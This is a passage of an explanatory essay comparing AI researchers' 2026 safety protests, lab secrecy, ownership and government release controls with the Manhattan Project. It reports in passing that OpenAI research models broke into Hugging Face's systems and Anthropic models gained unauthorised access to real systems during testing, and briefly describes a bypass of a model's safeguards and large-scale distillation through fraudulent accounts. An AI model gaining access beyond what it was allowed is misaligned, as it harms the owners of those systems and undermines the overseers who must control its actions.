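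### What companies and the government did next

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within a day. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with his own chief scientist. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* quotes him as saying that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions".

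Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company had also deactivated the research model involved. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. The companies took these steps mainly in response to the incidents, and it is hard to say whether the statement also influenced them. The steps did not last long at OpenAI, which began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the statement.

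President Trump's first reaction was encouraging for the signers. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reported that he had floated further controls on AI development, and his administration had already restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI that summer. But by mid-September he opposed a slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that two days after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down, he dismissed the idea on the grounds that whoever wins with AI wins.

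David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, told the companies to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for something in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, says he wanted liability for harmful products, not government approval, to keep the companies in check. By 25 September, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, had contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The July signers had asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, not for a slowdown itself, but since Trump did not want one, he had little reason to build the tools for it.

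### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not make such decisions alone, and urged researchers who had stayed to call for different conditions.

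Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, though he believed it was trying its best. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, another senior researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

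Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki had argued that more powerful models would help make later ones safe. But he also called racing towards self-improving AI risky, and supported both voluntary slowing and binding rules. A critic of the companies could therefore find the same worries in the writing of the companies' own leaders.

Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety since 2023. Coxon attracted far more attention than earlier critics, with more than 115 million views. He also had more to lose than someone signing a statement. He told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested. The company was about to go public at a reported valuation approaching $2 trillion.

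### How the protests compare with 1945

Seventy people at the Met Lab signed the Szilárd petition. Daniels's poll suggests that the laboratory had about 225 academic staff, not counting the groups he left out, so perhaps 30% of them signed. The signers made up about 1% of all the scientists in the Manhattan Project. The comparable share at AI companies in 2026 is closer to 1% than to 30%.

| | Szilárd petition, 1945 | Maven letter, 2018 | OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Right to warn, 2024 | Google classified work, 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
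|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signers and share of staff | 70; about 30% of Met Lab scientists | About 4,000; 5% | Over 700; over 90% | 13, of whom 5 were current staff | Over 600; under 1% | 1,171; about 4% at three companies |
| Seniority | Mostly working scientists | Mostly ordinary staff | Nearly everyone | Mostly former staff | Mostly ordinary staff | Ordinary staff, chief scientists and a chief executive |
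| Publicity | Secret until 1958 | Public within weeks | Public at once | Public at once | Since made public | Public at once |
| Request | Offer Japan detailed terms before using the bomb | Cancel the contract; build no war technology | Reinstate Altman; replace the board | Protect staff who warn of risks | Refuse classified AI contracts | Help build tools to pace AI |
| Recipient | President Truman | Google's chief executive | OpenAI's board | AI companies | Google's chief executive | US government |
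| Response | Stimson's office filed it away | Google let the contract lapse | Altman returned | Some legal protection in 2025 | Google signed | Two companies agreed; Trump opposed slowing down |
| Reprisal | The Army listed the signers; some lost access to secret work | None known | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The names on the July statement suggest that AI researchers have far more influence than the physicists had. No member of the Military Policy Committee signed Szilárd's petition, whereas Amodei can decide what Anthropic trains and sells. Less senior researchers also have unusual bargaining power. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), summarising an Axios report, says that competition has raised some pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars and that researchers openly criticise their employers' decisions.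 It links this pressure to OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for a further $25 million in political spending.

But most of the executives had this influence before they signed, and the request did not call on their companies to do anything. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in mid-July that the heads of the leading laboratories already broadly agreed on regulation. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the company, whereas a Meta employee who signed may have taken a greater risk, given Zuckerberg's views.

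The evidence fits the second reading better. The employees who asked Google in April to give up revenue had no visible success, but those who asked Washington for help in July had their employers' support within a day. The closest wartime parallel to the July statement may be the memoranda Bush and Conant sent Stimson in 1944 urging international control. They were also running the work they wanted placed under that control, and they did not offer to stop it.

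A request that asks little of its signers can still be useful. One reader of Mowshowitz's article, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that public statements from credible people give officials cover to act. Another was reminded of the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and "just didn't end up being a very important voice". This second reader overlooked the physicists' part in defeating the May–Johnson bill. But the physicists had allies in Congress, while the July signers addressed their request to an administration that wanted to win the race.

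## 2019 to 2026: secrecy, ownership and state power at AI labs compared with 1945

The researchers who signed the July statement could address Washington openly, but what they can achieve also depends on whether rivals copy their work, their employers overrule them, or the government restricts what they build. The Manhattan Project's scientists faced each of these pressures in a different form.

### From published papers to trade secrets

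In 2017 Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's leading language models, and competitors built on it. OpenAI began to hold back in February 2019, when it described a language model called GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full one in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates had already built their own copy in August, with about $50,000 worth of computing.

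Competition then became a stronger reason for secrecy. OpenAI disclosed the size and structure of GPT-3 in 2020. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. The labs still publish a good deal, including safety research and test results for new models, but not enough for outsiders to rebuild a leading model.

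The physicists of 1939 had to persuade every laboratory to keep quiet, and Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end their pact. A company can keep its research secret without anyone else's agreement and has a reason to, since secrecy protects its lead, so commercial secrecy should last longer than the voluntary kind. But it is less suited to containing dangerous knowledge, because a company hides what competitors could use, which may be harmless. It can also keep the same material from regulators and the public. Breit's committee circulated withheld papers among the physicists working on fission, whereas an AI lab that discovers a dangerous flaw in a training method may have commercial reasons not to explain it fully to other labs that use the method.

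### How secrets leave a lab

Los Alamos had no American competitor that could hire its staff, whereas AI researchers change employers often and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the July statement as Meta's chief scientist, had come from OpenAI a year earlier. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law forbids employees to take documents, but they still remember which experiments failed. Kurchatov's physicists saved time in much the same way, by learning which approaches to skip.

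The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, an engineer Google hired in 2019. From May 2022 he copied more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, another employee scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would.

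Ding was also working with two Chinese start-ups, one of which he had founded. Checks on outside business interests might have caught him, but financial checks would have missed the Soviet Union's best sources. A lab today has to watch for both kinds of spy, but it cannot read its employees' mail as the Army did.

Rivals can also learn from a model without getting inside the company. They send it many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Anthropic had a stake in the matter, since it was also arguing for tighter chip export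 controls. The figures do not show how much the copying helped, because these companies also employ capable researchers.

An AI company has to expose its model's behaviour to earn money from it. The bomb had no equivalent weakness, because people who saw Hiroshima learned that it worked but very little about how to build one.

Some developers give their models away by publishing the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leaders by about three months on average, so anyone who can wait that long has no need to steal a leading model. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious users, for example by helping them develop biological weapons. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that a developer loses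 control of a model once it publishes the weights. He thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The nearest wartime parallel is the Smyth Report, but Groves made sure that it left out implosion.

### What a thief still has to build

Ord divides the work of making a bomb into "insight", which a few talented people can supply suddenly, and "grind", which takes money and labour. Soviet spies such as Fuchs mostly stole insight, and they could not supply the materials or plants that the grind required. According to Ord, a uranium bomb needed about 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes of it, along with 2,000 tonnes of graphite. Building the plant accounted for 89% of US spending on gaseous diffusion.

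Someone who copies a model's weights also gets the product of its training, which takes an enormous amount of computing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A single server with eight advanced AI chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold about 1.1 terabytes, enough to load the whole model. With suitable software, a thief could have it running within days. The wartime equivalent would be stealing a finished plutonium core that the thief could duplicate for free.

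| What the spy takes | What the recipient still needs | How long before it works |
|---|---|---|
| The implosion bomb's design, 1945 | Uranium, reactors, a chemical plant, explosives experts | About four years |
| A method of training AI | Many chips, data, skilled engineers | Months |
| A model's weights | A server with suitable chips | Days |

With one server, the thief could serve only a limited number of users. Running thousands of copies at once would take a data centre, and training a better model would take far more chips and the people to use them. Stolen weights also lose much of their value within months as newer models appear, whereas the 1945 bomb design was still fully useful to the Soviet Union four years later. Theft is therefore a more immediate danger for AI than it was for the bomb, but a single theft does less to make the thief a lasting rival.

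Governments can still control the hardware. Groves tried to gain control of the world's uranium and failed because low-grade ore was common. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and a country without these chips cannot mine a substitute. But it can buy chips through intermediaries, rent them abroad or develop its own, so this control may also be temporary.

### Would Los Alamos-level security be enough?

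Ord warned that even Los Alamos-level security would not keep an AI lab's ideas from its rivals for long. He based this warning on the success of Soviet spies, estimating that key ideas from the British and American programmes took between two months and two years to reach Moscow.

He saw some merit in the objection that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, including a large spy network and many communists willing to help. But he suggested that a commitment to open technology might motivate people to leak, as communism had. Ding's case suggests that ambition can also motivate them.

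The record since then partly supports Ord. The copy of GPT-2 appeared six months after the original. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method and weights. Both delays fall within Ord's range.

But no one has shown that either case depended on a spy, and neither company had security like that of Los Alamos, so the cases do not test his claim directly. They suggest instead that leads are short because capable researchers can often find a method once they know one exists, as Soviet physicists did with the uranium lattice. If that is the main cause, rivals could follow within months even if a lab caught every spy.

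Ord's argument is weaker when it infers from leaked ideas that rivals would be "only just behind". The Soviet Union had a summary of the MAUD report in 1941 but did not test its first bomb until 1949. Britain, whose physicists had worked on the American bomb, followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Ideas spread much faster than the ability to use them. A company or country with far more chips than its rivals could keep a lead even if its methods leaked.

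Model weights may be easier to protect than the ideas Ord was writing about. A researcher can memorize an idea, but a terabyte of weights has to be copied over a network or onto a drive. A lab can keep the weights on a few machines and limit how quickly data leaves them. Barnett and Scher treat securing weights and securing algorithms as separate problems for this kind of reason. Los Alamos-level security might therefore prevent the theft of weights, which would be the most damaging, while doing little to stop the leaks of ideas that concerned Ord.

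Perfect secrecy could also have drawbacks. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that governments deter one another by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher observe that this requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress. A lab would probably struggle to achieve both reliably.

Ord's advice to study safety while building is sound either way, because a lab cannot know how long its lead will last.

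### Several owners instead of one

During the war the government was the only customer for the bomb. DuPont built the plutonium plants for a fee of one dollar over its costs and gave up any patents. Nobody stood to make a fortune from finishing the weapon, and no physicist could take the design to a competing firm. By contrast, several AI companies sell similar products, and their investors expect a return.

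Anthropic has tried to limit its investors' power. Its filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders almost no control. According to *Fortune*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share, held by a company of their own. Their control ends if their number in that company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the vote.

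This arrangement could let Anthropic turn down profitable work that its leaders think dangerous, and they had already done so in the dispute with the Pentagon before the company went public. But it does not protect Anthropic from competitors, customers who can leave, or the government, and it does not guarantee that the founders will judge well. The Military Policy Committee also concentrated great power in a few people, but it answered to an elected President. Anthropic's founders answer to each other and, through the board, to trustees whom the public does not choose.

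Competition gives AI researchers more freedom than the physicists had, because they can refuse a project without giving up their profession. But it also gives them less influence over the technology as a whole, because when one AI company refuses a job, another can take it. In 1945, no American company would have finished the bomb if the Army had abandoned it.

### Many releases instead of one use decision

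The Interim Committee took less than a month to settle its advice on using the bomb. An AI company makes a release decision for every new model, often several times a year, and its customers then decide how to use it. Gibbons's comparison with a President's sole power to launch nuclear weapons is therefore more accurate about who makes the decision than about the decision itself.

Frequent releases give a company chances to correct its mistakes. It can release a model to a small group of users first, as OpenAI partly did with GPT-2, and later tighten safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs on the company's own computers. Truman could not undo the first two bombings, although he could stop a third. A company loses the advantage of being able to correct its mistakes when it publishes a model's weights.

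A series of small steps is harder for researchers to protest than a single decision. Franck and Szilárd knew which decision they wanted to change and roughly when officials would make it. Each new AI model is usually only somewhat more capable than the one before, so employees may never agree on which release went too far. Some risks also arise before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still being tested, so a rule about what the public can use would not have stopped them.

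### The order of 12 June

Until 2026 the companies decided what to release largely by themselves. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials became alarmed about hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new way to attack computer systems.

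The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

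Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's country, so an export order can restrict what a company shows its own staff. In 1940 Briggs dissolved a committee because Fermi and Szilárd were not US citizens. The 2026 order similarly cut researchers off from work they may have helped to do.

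Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had exposed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It said it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the American and British governments and others, and nobody had found a universal way around them.

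The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. But the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether it had overreacted. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acted under a law and through a process "grounded in technical facts".

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The administration reportedly approved a broad release on 8 July.

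### Rules that few people have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the big companies had read it but open-source developers had largely been left out. A coalition from the left and the right asked for its publication. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But in November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

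In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. After the war, Congress cut Britain off from atomic research that British scientists had worked on.

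Secrecy also affects the labs' own researchers. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* includes the objection that most of them have no security clearance. If the details stay classified, an engineer could spend months on a model without being allowed to know what test it has to pass. This resembles Groves's compartmentalisation of the Manhattan Project, except that Groves also chose what his engineers were trying to build.

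Conner had argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the framework was voluntary "in name only" because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is a progressive think tank, but the charge also came from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the executive order a disguised licensing regime in June. OpenAI's caution over GPT-5.6 fits this reading but does not prove it, since OpenAI may also have shared the government's concern about hacking.

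### How close this comes to 1945

Control over the release of AI models has moved towards the wartime pattern. A few officials can now delay a model for unpublished reasons, under rules that most people cannot read. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes this as part of a wider habit of governing through executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a series of company-specific interventions that amounted to a "shadow AI policy".

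The government still does not own the models, hire the researchers or decide what the companies will build next. Anthropic also had more independence than any Manhattan Project contractor. It could announce the order within hours and dispute it in public, whereas Groves had Szilárd's petition classified. It was also already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

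The 1946 law is a closer comparison than the wartime project in one respect, because it governed a technology in peacetime. But Congress passed it after months of public argument, and the scientists helped to shape it. No comparable law authorises the 2026 system. Conner worries that a President could use that system to favour one company over another, or to give one political party early access to a powerful model. These abuses are hypothetical, and he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant that power temporarily and to require disclosure and court review.

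So far the administration has used its power to keep certain AI abilities from foreigners and hackers. It has not tried to slow AI development as a whole, and Trump rejected that idea in September. Stronger state control would not necessarily bring the slower pace that some researchers want, since in the Manhattan Project the state took control to go faster.

### Could the United States classify AI research?

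The government can classify research that it carries out, pays for or controls, and a lab that takes on classified work accepts secrecy. Classifying what a private company or university discovers by itself is much harder. Restricted Data, a category Congress created in 1946, covers such discoveries about atomic weapons, but no equivalent exists for AI.

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to create one. American courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it claims power over a question of great economic and political importance. A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and whether it did might depend on what the government tried to keep secret.

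The main guide is a 1990s case about Snuffle, an encryption program by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The government required a licence to export it, and he argued that this stopped him from teaching and publishing his work. A district court agreed that the program was speech. An appeals court later distinguished the source code that programmers read from the object code that only instructs a machine. None of this became binding precedent. Mark and Scher reason that the algorithms used to train AI are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think the weights, which can be a trillion numbers, are probably not protected, because people don't use them to explain ideas to each other.

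Vagle (2026) says in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech. He advises lawmakers to build free speech protections into any licensing system in case the courts decide that they are.

Courts would treat a government ban on publishing a paper as a prior restraint, which they almost never allow. The test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 is whether publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In September 2025 Mark and Scher doubted that the government could meet this test for AI, since nobody had yet shown AI causing destruction. The break-ins of 2026 give the government more evidence. But a paper about a training method is still several steps away from any particular attack, whereas the judge in the *Progressive* case of 1979 could cite a weapon that everyone knew would work.

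A licence to release a model is easier to defend. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for when a licence affects speech:

1. The standards for approval are clear.
2. The decision comes quickly.
3. The applicant can go to court.
4. The government has to justify a refusal.

Courts have also let the government restrict help to terrorist groups without proof that an attack was imminent. Those rulings could support limits on AI models that would help people make biological weapons.

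The June order does badly by these standards because the threshold was secret and the letter to Anthropic did not explain the danger. If a court decided that a model's weights or outputs count as speech, the government would have trouble defending such an order. The June order lasted only eighteen days, too short for the courts to settle the question.

Even a valid secrecy law might be hard to enforce. Prosecutors may have to reveal secret information to convict someone of leaking it, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. Classifying AI research would also exclude many of the people who do it. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The wartime project had cleared Fermi and other refugees from enemy countries because it could not do without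 them. A classified AI programme would have to make similar exceptions or work with a much smaller staff.

### Quitting, speaking and staying

AI researchers are far freer to explain why they leave than Manhattan Project scientists were. Rotblat had to hide his reasons in order to leave Los Alamos, while Coxon posted his on X, where millions of people read them. No law treats ordinary criticism of an AI lab as espionage.

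AI researchers have more to lose financially than the Manhattan Project's physicists, whose government salaries did not depend on whether the bomb succeeded. Labs give researchers much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and those who leave early lose the unvested shares. Until 2024, OpenAI also threatened in its exit documents to take back departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company. An employee who has become rich can more easily afford to resign, but has a personal reason to hope that the company does not slow down.

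Confidentiality agreements limit what critics can prove. A former employee can usually say that a lab is careless, but could be sued for publishing the internal test results behind that opinion. The public therefore hears many warnings and has little way to check them. Critics of the hydrogen bomb had a similar problem after 1950, when they could state their objections but not the technical facts. California's whistleblower law helps people report to the authorities more than it helps them argue their case in the press.

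Foreign researchers take the largest personal risk. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after leaving a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A well-known scientist can find a new employer in that time, but a junior engineer who has just criticised the industry might not. Since the June order, foreign staff also know the government can cut off their access to a model while they are still employed.

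### When AI does the research

Physicists kept some bargaining power after 1945 because the government still needed them. More than half of the staff left Los Alamos within a year of the war, and weapons work slowed. Even after Truman's 1950 order, physicists took another year to find a promising design for the hydrogen bomb, and the government could not have guaranteed one by a certain date by paying for more factories.

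AI labs may be able to escape this dependence on researchers. AI already writes most of their code and does a growing share of their research. A researcher's bargaining power depends on how much the work would slow down without them and how long it would take to replace them. Both shrink if the company can give the work to more copies of a model. Running those copies requires computing power, which researchers cannot take with them when they resign.

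If models do the routine work at AI labs, the few people who choose the experiments and judge the results could gain influence, because losing one of them would harm a lab more. Turner made a similar assumption when he tried to persuade Dean instead of organising hundreds of engineers. But models are also taking over some of this judgement, so the influence may not last.

A largely automated lab would also be easier to keep secret. The Manhattan Project employed thousands of scientists, any of whom might have spied, as Fuchs did, or objected, as Szilárd did. A few dozen people directing many AI agents would include fewer possible spies and fewer people who could object or tell the public what was happening. The agents would create their own security problems, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, but a company would not have to persuade them to stay.

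The people who control the computers would gain most of the power that researchers lost. The physicists' influence fell in 1945 once they had finished the design, but AI researchers could lose theirs while the most important design work is still under way. Those who want to set conditions therefore have a reason to do so soon.
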